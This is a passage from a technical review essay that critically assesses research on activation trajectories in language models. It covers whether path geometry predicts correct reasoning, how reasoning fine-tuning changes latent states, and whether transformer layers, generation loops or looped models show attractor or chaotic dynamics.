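The first measure is the distance from the previous token at the same layer, and the second is the size of one layer's update. The researchers drew heat maps with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Because the answers vary in length, they stretched or compressed each one to a common scale before averaging. The heat maps avoid the distortions of projecting a path onto a few axes, but they don't show direction.

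In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, activations moved more in right answers than in wrong ones, especially toward the end. This difference was spread over many of the higher layers for movement between tokens, but concentrated in a few for layer updates. Both differences were much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and weaker for subjects such as history and law than for mathematics and physics.

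This partly agrees with Sun and colleagues, who also found that late moves were longer in right answers, but the agreement is too loose to count as a replication. Sun and colleagues found the difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Furuya and Tanimura saw little difference. The measurements also differ, because a move between the ends of two steps can be long even if each token moves an ordinary distance.

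Furuya and Tanimura combined the two distances into a single score, StALT. For each token, it takes a weighted average of $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ over the layers, with weights proportional to $e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}}$ at the default setting, and then averages over tokens. A layer with an update of length 30 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with length 20, so the score may often depend on a single layer.

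An appendix compares the score's AUC with that of a simple predictor that rates answers with fewer tokens as more likely to be right.

| Model | GSM8K, length | GSM8K, StALT | MATH-500, length | MATH-500, StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
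| gpt-oss-20b | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

StALT beat length in only two of the twelve comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it did slightly better than length for all three Qwen3 models in the table, but much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

The two predictors may also be related. Suppose activations move 10 units per token while the model reasons and 12 units per token during a 200-token conclusion. The average is 10.4 for a 1,000-token answer and 10.1 for a 4,000-token answer, even though the model behaves the same way in both. Furuya and Tanimura checked for such an effect by comparing answers of similar length, and found that StALT still predicted correctness. They show this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

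A high StALT score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned well. Turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised its StALT score, accuracy and output length. When Furuya and Tanimura trained the model on worked solutions to the test questions, its accuracy rose slightly while its StALT score fell steadily. They take this as a sign that memorized patterns had replaced internal reasoning, but the training also changed the model's writing style, which could alter the distances between tokens.

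### Does the shape of the path follow the logic?

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning is a smooth flow through activation space and that logic controls its velocity. They open with a three-dimensional PCA plot of six answers to one MATH-500 problem. Successive points represent longer and longer portions of the same answer, so neighboring points share most of their text and should lie close together whatever the answer argues. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the paths look more random without the accumulated context. Nor can such data test the claim of smoothness, since a smooth curve can pass through any finite sequence of points. They concede that a rigorous test is impossible and show only that the step lengths in these six answers have no abrupt jumps.

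The main evidence comes from a separate experiment that doesn't use the PCA plot. GPT-5 wrote 2,430 arguments from 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps, with versions on 20 topics and in four languages. Zhou and colleagues ran the arguments through six models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each step, they averaged the last-layer activations of its tokens to get a position $y_t$. The velocity is the difference $y_t - y_{t-1}$, and the curvature is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle through three successive positions. The researchers then compared arguments with the same template, topic or language. These are the results for Qwen3 0.6B, measured by cosine similarity for position and velocity and by correlation for curvature.

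| What the arguments share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical template | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Template, with steps in random order | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Positions depend mostly on language, while velocity and curvature depend more on the template. The other five models gave similar numbers, so the pattern is consistent. Part of it follows from subtraction. If a position is roughly the sum of a language component, a topic component and a component $s_t$ for the individual step, then

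$$y_t-y_{t-1} \approx s_t-s_{t-1},$$

because language and topic stay the same throughout an argument and cancel out. What remains is whatever distinguishes one step from the next. This may be its logical role, but a template can also fix the length of a sentence, the use of words such as "if" and "therefore," and the point at which an earlier clause returns.

Putting the steps of each argument in its own random order does not distinguish between these explanations. The fifth step of one version would no longer correspond to the fifth step of another, so similarity in sentence length would disappear along with similarity in logic. A more informative control would apply the same random order to every version of a template. That would break the argument but keep matching sentences aligned, so any similarity that remained could not come from valid reasoning.

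Zhou and colleagues did not study text that the models wrote themselves, and they state that they cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar measures could identify correct answers. They gave models a question followed by one of its possible answers and recorded the activations of every token at every layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the speed of movement across layers was better for picking the right option than the other simple measures, which included acceleration and curvature, but its performance varied between data sets. On Qwen2.5-14B, none of these measures came close to the model's own accuracy.

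Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the full sequence of layer updates, with all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. They used an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence in order. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on eight other data sets, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear probe on one middle layer. Most of these data sets test common sense or reading comprehension, and the models only evaluated answers supplied to them. The result may therefore not apply to a chain of reasoning that a model writes itself.

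The comparison favors the LSTM, because it receives every layer and every token and can learn nonlinear rules. Two further tests are more informative:

| Trained on | LSTM on updates | LSTM on activations | Updates without order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.3% | 83.6% | 73.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.3% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.7% |

A different network that ignored the order of the updates did 4 to 6 points worse on other data sets. This suggests that order is useful, although the change of network may explain some of the gap. The evidence for using updates instead of activations is weaker, because activations did better in two of the three comparisons. Damirchi and colleagues argue that updates reveal the process of reasoning, while activations contain too much information about particular words. But updates also depend on the words, because each layer computes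 them from the activations.

The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1 percent. A general sign of valid reasoning should not work better than training on the task, so the way the options were presented may have given the answer away. This result needs explaining before anyone relies on the transfer figures.

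The paper's figure shows smooth green paths for right answers and jagged red ones for wrong answers. According to the caption, the projection is supervised (the method used the labels to choose the axes) and amplifies the separation. As with the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, the separation would be evidence only if it held for paths that were not used to choose the axes.

### What reasoning training changes

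Sun and colleagues found that the regions for different steps already exist in the base model, and that reasoning training mainly affects the layer at which a probe can tell them apart. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues looked for changes over time instead in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026). They compared four base models with reasoning models built on them, with sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of math problems and one general test. Like Carson and Reisizadeh, they recorded an activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a model that switches among a few states.

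Harrasse and colleagues reduced the activations with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience, rather than PCA. CEBRA trains a network to place successive sentences of the same answer close together and to keep distant sentences, or sentences from other problems, apart. It therefore keeps information that helps identify neighboring sentences, even if that information accounts for little of the variance. They derived a condition under which CEBRA improves predictions. Roughly, the improvement in telling the states apart must exceed a penalty for the size of possible errors. The condition held substantially more often for the reasoning models than for the base models.

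This preference creates two problems. A CEBRA plot of an orderly path is weak evidence of order, because the training pulls neighboring points together. If the method suits reasoning models better, it may also exaggerate their difference from base models. Harrasse and colleagues addressed the first problem by retraining CEBRA with randomly chosen, nonadjacent sentences in place of neighbors. The differences between base and reasoning models remained in all 12 combinations of model and data set they tested.

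The title suggests that reasoning training makes states last longer, but the averages are less consistent. The table lists the base model first and the reasoning model second.

| Models | Chance of staying in a state | States in use | Transition structure | Stay chance − 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70, 0.82 | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78, 0.79 | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
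| Qwen-14B | 0.78, 0.77 | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74, 0.79 | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

In Llama-8B, the average stay in a state rises from about 3.3 to 5.6 sentences. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, it hardly changes, but the reasoning models use about twice as many states.

Harrasse and colleagues regard transition structure as the most consistent difference, since it rises in all four pairs. It measures how far the probabilities of the next state, given the current one, differ from a uniform distribution. But if staying in the same state is the only option with a probability above uniform, the measure equals the probability of staying minus one over the number of states. This formula, shown in the last column, reproduces every reported value to within 0.02. The measure therefore adds almost nothing to the two columns before it, and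 does not show that the models move between states in a more organized order.

Other controls suggest that the states depend on the order of the sentences. The difference between base and reasoning models persisted when Harrasse and colleagues kept only problems that both had solved, so correctness cannot explain it. Shuffling the sentences sharply shortened the stays in each state and made the switching model perform worse than a single linear rule. But shuffling would disrupt any coherent text, because neighboring sentences usually share a subject.

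They also used the states to choose among partial answers. Their method generated four openings, kept the one with the highest score and then generated further attempts. It beat a majority vote over complete answers in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 points on average across all 12. The largest gain, from 87.5 to 100 percent, came in a setting where the majority vote varied by 21.7 points between runs. The score also included other measures of quality, so the gains do not show how much the states contributed.

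The main text does not report a comparison in which the base and reasoning models process the same text. Each model wrote its own answers, and reasoning models tend to write longer ones, with more checking and restarting. Longer answers provide more data, which can support more states, and a different style can change how long each state lasts. If both models were given the same text, any remaining difference in the paths would have to come from their internal processing.

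## Testing for attractors in an ordinary transformer

The states that Harrasse and colleagues fitted can last for several sentences, and this kind of persistence is often what people mean when they call something in a language model an attractor. The mathematical definition also requires a repeated update rule, and a single pass through an ordinary transformer contains none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the path from a token's embedding to the last layer is

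$$h_{32} = f_{32}(f_{31}(\dots f_1(h_0)\dots)),$$

where each $f_\ell$ has its own weights and also depends on the other tokens in the text. Jaca and colleagues call such a system non-autonomous. It makes sense to ask where 8 ends up under the halving rule, because the halving can go on forever. Llama stops after 32 steps, and layer 11 may move an activation that layer 10 would have left alone. Convergence in the strict sense is therefore undefined across its layers.

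### Contraction over a few layers

Researchers can test a weaker property. Take two activations that are close together at layer $a$, run both through the model to layer $b$, and compute

$$c = \frac{\lVert h'_b-h_b\rVert}{\lVert h'_a-h_a\rVert}.$$

If $c$ is below 1, these layers contracted this pair of states. Contraction needs no repetition, so it can hold over ten layers or only one, but whether it holds depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the layers also make both activations longer:

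| | Layer $a$ | Layer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the states | 1 | 3 |
| Norm of each state | 10 | 60 |
| Relative distance | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The distance between the states triples in absolute terms but halves in relative terms, so they diverge by the first measure and converge by the second. Cosine similarity, which compares only directions, rises from 0.995 to almost 0.999, which also suggests convergence.

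Relative distance is a reasonable measure because Llama rescales each activation before it enters the attention part or the MLP, so their outputs depend on its direction but not its length. But relative distance can also fall simply because the norms grow. If the layers had added exactly the same vector to both states, the distance between them would have stayed at 1, and the relative distance would have fallen to 1/60, or 0.017. Compared with that baseline, the layers in the example pushed the states apart. Reports of convergence should therefore give the absolute distance, the relative distance and the growth of the norms.

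Contraction also depends on direction. For a small displacement $\delta$, a layer acts like a matrix $J_\ell$, its Jacobian, which turns $\delta$ at the input into $J_\ell\delta$ at the output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed these matrices in the full space for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token of 1,000 passages. In layers 5 to 19, only 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1, which might suggest that these layers contract most displacements.

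Eigenvalues are a poor guide to a single pass, however. Take the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns the displacement (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Applying the matrix ten times would shrink the original displacement to about 0.2. The eigenvalues describe what happens over many repetitions, but an ordinary transformer runs each layer only once. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the early and middle layers are strongly non-normal, meaning that their matrices have this mismatch between eigenvalues and the effect of a single application.

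They also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together to see how a displacement at the start affects the final state. To count the directions that matter, they used the effective rank,

$$e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the combined matrix stretches different directions. It came to 6.7, and they conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive. The measure doesn't quite support this, because it compares the directions only with one another. If a model stretched one direction by a factor of 1,000 and left the other 4,095 exactly as they were, the effective rank would be about 1.06, although nothing had shrunk. The low value shows that a few directions grow much more than the rest. Training produces most of this concentration. In OLMo 3 7B, another open model, the effective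 rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it.

The calculation also omits any effect that depends on attention to other tokens, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through an isolated copy of the layer, as if its token were the only one in the context. These effects may be large. Jaca and colleagues estimated the largest stretching factor of attention across a whole sequence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and found that it was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

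Even if each layer stretches some displacements by a large factor, the whole pass may not. If one layer triples displacements to the north and the next triples those to the east, a displacement to the north grows threefold, not ninefold. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports this in two small Pythia models. Training made individual layers more sensitive, but it also made the directions that successive layers stretch less aligned, so the whole pass stretched displacements only moderately.

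Jaca and colleagues measured disturbances that grew, leveled off and then shrank across the layers. In the middle of the model, the size of the gap was proportional to the size of the initial disturbance, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, so the layers behaved almost like a single linear map over the range they tested. These small disturbances showed no sign of the threshold that a basin with an edge would produce, where displacements below a certain size die out and larger ones persist.

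### The displacement experiment

Fernando and Guitchounts' earlier paper contains the best-known direct test, which Fernando and Guitchounts describe as "teleporting" the activations. It goes as follows.

1. Fit PCA to the 64,000 last-token activations from 1,000 WikiText passages, with all the layers pooled, and keep the first two components.
2. Lay a grid over this plane, typically 10 points by 10.
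3. Turn each grid point $(z_1, z_2)$ into a full activation, $x = \mu + z_1u_1 + z_2u_2$, where $\mu$ is the average of all the recorded activations.
4. Run the model on the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replace the activation entering the attention part of one layer with $x$.
5. Let the remaining layers run, project the new activations onto the same plane, and draw an arrow for the movement over the next 12 recording points, which is six layers.

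They repeated this at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31. If the path were attractor-like, the arrows should lead back to it.

The third step changes much more than the position on the plot. It sets the other 4,094 components to their averages, so even using a grid point at the sentence's own position erases almost everything specific to the sentence. The averages are also taken over all layers, and they reflect the late layers most because activations grow with depth. An activation inserted at layer 0 may therefore be far larger than any the model normally produces there. A useful control would be to insert the sentence's own two coordinates with the other components averaged. Any change in that run would come from averaging the other components, not from the displacement.

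Judging the return in the same plane is also a problem, because a displaced activation can come back to its old place on the plot while remaining far away in the other dimensions. Similarly, a random walk with a pull toward a center seems to reach that center on a plot while staying on a shell far from it. All 100 inserted activations also start identical outside the plane, so comparing them with one another tests for contraction in only two of the 4,096 dimensions.

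Arrows that point toward the path don't necessarily show that displaced runs are returning to it. If the next layers add the same vector whatever the starting point, all the arrows are parallel. Those that start behind the path then point toward it and those that start ahead point away, but the distances between the runs stay the same. Contraction would make the arrows converge. The undisturbed run also keeps moving, so a displaced run should be compared with the undisturbed run's position six layers later, not its position at the time of the displacement.

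The two published versions of the experiment disagree about where the effect occurs.

| Displaced at | Results in the full paper | Results in the conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Highly variable, often ending far from the normal path | Pull toward the original position |
| Layer 7 | More robust recovery | Pull toward the original position |
| Layers 15 and 23 | More robust recovery | Orderly movement, but not toward the original position |
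| Layer 31 | Even worse than layer 0 | Orderly movement, but not toward the original position |

The full paper's abstract attributes attractor-like dynamics to the lower layers, and its discussion describes self-correction as most robust there. The shorter conference version, in which Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary, matches the abstract. But the full paper's results section reports lower variance and smaller errors after displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 than at layer 0. The two accounts may rest on different measures, since an arrow can point back at first even if the run ends far away. The opportunity to recover also differs between layers, because a displacement at layer 0 passes through the whole model and one at layer 31 passes through only that layer.

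Neither account can establish a general pattern from a single test sentence. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that teleporting may not show how the model would respond to subtler changes, and they propose adding noise or swapping activations between texts.

### Could the other tokens restore the state?

The paper doesn't specify which tokens received the inserted activation. If only the last one did, the activations of the earlier tokens were unchanged, because in a model like Llama a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Attention in later layers could then carry the same information about "Dave" and "afraid" to the last token as in the normal run. This could restore the right prediction even if the layers had no tendency to shrink displacements.

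Whether the other tokens could also bring back the activation depends on whether distance is measured in absolute terms or relative to the activation's size. Suppose the displaced run starts at 5 on one axis and the original run at 0, and the other tokens add 20 units along that axis in both runs. The coordinates are then 25 and 20. The runs are still 5 units apart, but they may appear to meet on a plot large enough to show the whole path. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the displacement disappears in absolute terms only if a later layer writes something close to its opposite. An MLP could do this, and so could attention, if the displaced token attends to the others differently or writes the negative of its own content.

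Researchers can separate these cases by repeating the experiment with attention to the earlier tokens blocked, or by displacing every token's activation. The return should disappear if it depends on intact context. If Fernando and Guitchounts replaced every token's activation with the same vector, no intact context remained, and any return must have come from the weights.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensated after researchers removed earlier ones. When activations return after being displaced, the cause could be a learned repair of this sort, which may work for some kinds of damage and fail for others.

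*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) works in the full space, adding a vector to the residual stream and tracking the difference from the undisturbed run. Over the following layers, cosine similarity between the two runs returns toward 1, and the difference along the added vector decays exponentially. The decay is more informative because growth shared by both runs can raise cosine similarity but can't produce the decay. Even so, the decay doesn't prove that the disturbed run recovers. If the model turns a push of 10 units north into a difference of 10 units east, the difference along the original direction is zero, but the states are as far apart as before. Measuring the full distance between the runs would show whether the disturbance shrinks.

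*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping its norm constant, and measures the effect at the second-to-last layer. Models are robust to small rotations, but more sensitive along some directions than others. We may therefore learn little about other directions from a grid along the two largest principal components.

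*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports the closest thing to a basin. It gradually moves the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's and records the model's output. The output hardly changes over a wide region, then changes abruptly at a boundary. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen as training continues or models get larger. But the paper defines these regions by the output, so two activations in the same region may stay well apart through most of the layers and still lead to the same prediction.

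### Do activations roll into valleys?

People often explain an attractor as a valley where a ball rolling downhill comes to rest. If activations behaved like the ball, they should move toward the places where many activations gather. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested this idea on two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

Quemy built an unusual kind of trajectory for each token in the vocabulary by averaging, at each layer, the activations at every position where that token came next. The average for "rain," for example, includes the activation at "heavy" in "heavy rain" and the one at "the" in "the rain." In 25,000 Wikipedia articles, 25,268 tokens occurred often enough to include. For Pythia-160M, each trajectory had 13 points, which Quemy projected onto 16 principal components.

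If $p(x)$ is the density of the points around $x$, the valley picture has the average step $a(x)$ follow

$$a(x) = D(x)\,\nabla \log p(x),$$

where $\nabla \log p$ points toward higher density and $D$ is a positive-definite matrix, which can stretch that direction or turn it by less than a right angle. Whatever $D$ is, the step must then have a positive component toward higher density at every point. Quemy estimated the direction of higher density from each point's 48 nearest neighbors and counted how often this was true.

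| | Steps toward higher density |
|---|---|
| Real trajectories | 48% |
| Real steps paired with another token's direction | 49% |
| Simulated systems that do follow the rule | 100% |

The real steps did no better than mismatched ones, and the simulations show that the test would have detected the effect. Most of each step is a movement that all the tokens share. This movement could have hidden a weaker pull, but removing it did not change the result. Activations that Quemy had not averaged showed almost no alignment either.

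This rules out the version of the valley picture in which the valleys are the most crowded regions, but the activations could still be descending some other landscape. The best landscape Quemy could fit accounted for 55 to 96 percent of the predictable movement, depending on the layer. The rest was rotation, which no landscape can produce. But he fitted a separate landscape to each transition between layers, so a valley at layer 5 may be a hill at layer 6. Even a good fit therefore doesn't show that the activations have anywhere to settle.

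The study also shows how projection changes the apparent motion. On 16 components, a curved rule predicted the next step better than a linear one at all 12 transitions. Quemy built an artificial flow that had the same starting points but was linear in the full space. On the 16 components, the curved rule still did better, and its advantage was 88 percent as large as in the real data, so most of the apparent curvature came from the shape of the cloud of points. In another artificial flow, which could not rotate in the full space, up to 23 percent of the predictable movement on the 16 components looked like rotation.

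Third, a simulation can make the layers seem to pull tokens together more than they do. When Quemy started new tokens at layer 0 and used the fitted rule to move them forward, their spread halfway through the model was only 53 percent of the real spread. The likely cause is that the simulation drew new random noise at every step, while the differences between real tokens persist. When Quemy gave each simulated token the sequence of errors from one real token, the spread stayed between 93 and 119 percent of the real spread, except at the final step.

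The averaging limits what the study can establish about a single forward pass, because no text produces the average activation before "rain." For tokens that occur only five times, the noise in the average is about 40 percent of the typical distance between tokens. The study also covers only two models, both small and from the same family.

### Related prompts and shared wording

Other researchers look for attractors by comparing prompts on the same subject. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) conjectures that the layers act as a contracting map that brings all the prompts about one concept, such as the Python programming language, to the same small region. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* tries to measure such an effect in the full space. It averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt, scales the result to length one, and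 computes a convergence index at each layer:

$$CI = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}.$$

$D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between prompts in the same category, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between prompts in different categories. The test used ten prompts about animals, ten about vehicles and ten about emotions. The index was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the middle-to-late layers, at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Qwen2.5 and 0.58 in TinyLlama. With randomly shuffled categories, the peaks were only 0.02 to 0.03.

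Despite its name, the index can rise without any convergence. If the distance within a category grows from 0.3 to 0.5 and the distance between categories grows from 0.35 to 1, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.50, even though prompts in the same category have moved apart. The paper would need to report $D_{\text{within}}$ separately to support its claim.

Shared wording could also produce values of this size. Suppose each prompt has ten tokens, and the activations of different tokens are perpendicular and equally long. Two prompts that share $k$ tokens then have a cosine similarity of $k/10$, which puts them $\sqrt{2(1-k/10)}$ apart. If prompts in the same category share six tokens and prompts in different categories share one, the index is

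$$\sqrt{1.8}-\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.45,$$

before the model has done any processing at all. The shuffled categories do not control for this, because shuffling breaks up shared words along with shared meaning.

Words alone should raise the index from the first layer, so the low early values are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out. If every averaged activation also contained the same vector, perpendicular to the rest and five times as long, all the distances after scaling would shrink by a factor of about 5.1, and the index would drop to 0.09. If later layers then reduced this common vector, the index would climb back to 0.45 without any change in how the prompts relate to one another.

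The first token's extreme activation is such a common vector, and it makes the reported peaks hard to explain. If this activation is the same in every prompt and only 30 times as long as each of the other nine, no two prompts can be more than about 0.14 apart, so an index of 0.41 would be impossible. The peaks could come from layers without extreme activations, or from a calculation that excludes the first token, though the paper does not mention excluding it.

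The paper's PCA plot of the animal prompts shows scattered points gathering into a compact region. This is weak evidence for another reason, which is that the axes come from layer 0 alone, so the plot omits any new directions along which later layers separate the prompts. The data themselves are also in doubt, because the caption of a different figure, on ambiguous words, attributes its result to "mock data" and gives a value of 6.5 where the text gives 5.6. The paper describes all its findings as observational, and the numbers need to be reproduced before readers can rely on them.

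Better-controlled comparisons suggest that meaning has more influence on activations in deeper layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares activations between pairs of models, using intact sentences, paraphrases and sentences with their words scrambled. At the first layer, the models align nearly as well on scrambled sentences as on intact ones, but alignment on scrambled sentences declines with depth. Alignment on paraphrases moves closer to that on intact sentences and exceeds that on scrambled ones within the early layers. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), the similarity between paraphrases is low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

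*Identity as Attractor* (2026) uses a stricter control than random labels. It gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seven paraphrases of a document describing an AI agent, and documents with the same structure about other agents. The matching structure controls for format, but the paraphrases still share some vocabulary, especially in their blocks of commands. Adding scrambled versions would test how much the shared vocabulary matters.

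Even a clear result would show only that different inputs lead to similar activations. To show contraction, a researcher would have to displace an activation partway through the model and find that it moves back toward the group in the full activation space.

### Feeding the text back

When a model generates text, it does apply one rule repeatedly. It takes the text so far as input, adds a token, and repeats this on the longer text with the same weights. If it always picks the most probable token and its input is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, the text in this window is the full state and determines the next state. The definition of an attractor therefore applies. The number of states is finite, so a model that never stopped would eventually repeat itself. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the 3,096-token window that Jaca and colleagues used, there are $10^{15,480}$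 possible windows, and the repetition might come far too late for anyone to see.

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos, in which a system stays within bounds but tiny differences between states grow exponentially:

$$d(t) \approx d_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. Their runs did not fit this curve well, because the gap between a disturbed run and the original jumped at the first differing token instead of growing smoothly. Before the jump, the exponent could be negative. So they also measured how many tokens the model wrote before the first difference.

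A jump of this kind can occur without chaos. Rounding to the nearest whole number sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, so a difference of 0.002 becomes 1 in a single step. Rounding again changes nothing, so the difference does not grow exponentially. Choosing the most probable token works similarly. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs then continue different texts. The experiment therefore shows that the output is sensitive to small changes, but it is weaker evidence of chaos in the mathematical sense.

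The disturbance changed the embeddings of the prompt, which the model could read again at every step, so it was not a one-time displacement either. Jaca and colleagues tested the effect of this repeated access by limiting how far back attention could reach.

| Reach of attention | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| The current token only | Never diverged |
| A few tokens | Diverged almost at once |
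| Intermediate | Never diverged |
| Long enough to keep the prompt in view | Diverged after a delay |

When attention had an intermediate reach, the runs produced the same tokens until the prompt was beyond attention's range, and after that no difference remained between them. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward. It also means the long-range runs are more like two systems with slightly different settings than one system started from two nearby points.

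*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) removes the jump by feeding a continuous output back into the model instead of a chosen token, so small differences can grow or shrink smoothly. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more equal, and the paper proves that the loop contracts when the temperature is high enough. When the temperature is low enough, it rules out chaos wherever the leading token keeps a clear margin over the second. This fits the results of Jaca and colleagues, whose runs separated when the leading token changed.

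Jaca and colleagues also drew recurrence plots, which are square grids with a mark at row $i$ and column $j$ if the activations at tokens $i$ and $j$ are close together. A diagonal line of marks means that the path stayed close to an earlier stretch of itself for a while. In the first layer, the marks were mostly isolated, as in random noise. Deeper layers had many short diagonals, which also occur in plots of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Solid blocks often coincided with passages on a single topic, and grid patterns appeared when the model wrote lists.

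Repeated text is a simpler explanation for some of the diagonals. If a model writes the same five-word phrase twice, the matching tokens tend to have similar activations and form a short diagonal. The number of marks is not informative, because Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share of all pairs, such as 3 percent, counted as close. A better control would be human writing passed through the same model. If that gave similar plots, the diagonals would reflect ordinary features of text rather than the model's own dynamics.

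Jaca and colleagues also acknowledge that a single activation is only part of the model's state, so a loop or cluster in a plot of single activations may not exist in the full state.

### Attractors in text

Some of the clearest repeated behavior appears in the text that models produce. Jaca and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who had language models paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result. The texts settled into periodic cycles. This comes close to the definition of an attractor, because the same instruction is applied to the previous output each time, and researchers can vary the starting text to test whether a cycle draws in nearby texts.

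Long conversations between copies of one model are another example. In the best-known case, the "spiritual bliss" state of Anthropic's Claude, they drift toward spiritual themes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) finds that the conversations of different models end in separate regions, even from the same opening. It calls these regions "attractor-like basins" and describes the term as an analogy. The regions remained when neutral roles replaced the debate roles of supporter and opponent, and when selected conversations were rerun with three random seeds. These controls show that the endpoints are repeatable, but showing that they attract would require pushing a settled conversation off course and checking whether it returns.

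The word "attractor" also appears where nothing is repeated. The forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* gave DeepSeek v3 1,000 long conversations, each ending with a request to describe the part of itself that felt "most alive." A separate model turned the answers into vectors, and several methods found five clusters after UMAP reduced their dimensions. Each conversation produced only one answer, so there was no sequence that could converge. The subject of the conversation strongly influenced the results, and near-pornographic conversations produced a "sensual" cluster. A commenter pointed out that the final question might have created the clusters and suggested trying a very different question.

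All of these are patterns in text, and none of the studies found a corresponding region in the model's activations. Recording the activations would not be enough to show that such a region exists. Two conversations that end in the same long passage will have similar activations there simply because the model is processing the same words.

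## Testing for attractors in models that repeat the same layers

An ordinary transformer has no repeated rule to test, but a looped model does. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers turn the text into an input $e$. The model then draws a random starting state $s_0$ and applies the same block of four layers over and over:

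$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}).$$

Two final layers convert the last state into probabilities for the next token. The number of repetitions averaged 32 in training, but users can choose more. While the text stays the same, $e$ and the weights are fixed, so $R$ is an update rule in the strict sense, and fixed points, orbits and basins have exact meanings. When the model adds a token to the text, the rule changes, and any test has to start again.

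This model's state has 5,280 numbers per token, or 105,600 for a text of 20 tokens. A plot of one token shows only a small part of that state. If an early token's state keeps oscillating, attention can make the states of later tokens oscillate too.

### Four tests in the full space

The simplest test measures each update relative to the size of the state:

$$\frac{\lVert s_{i+1}-s_i\rVert}{\lVert s_i\rVert}.$$

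If this ratio stays large, the state has not reached a fixed point. A small ratio is much harder to interpret, because steps can shrink forever without the state converging. For example, if the $n$th step has length $1/n$ and every step points in the same direction, the total distance the state moves grows without limit.

| Steps taken | Length of the latest step | Total distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
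| 10 | 0.1 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 14.39 |

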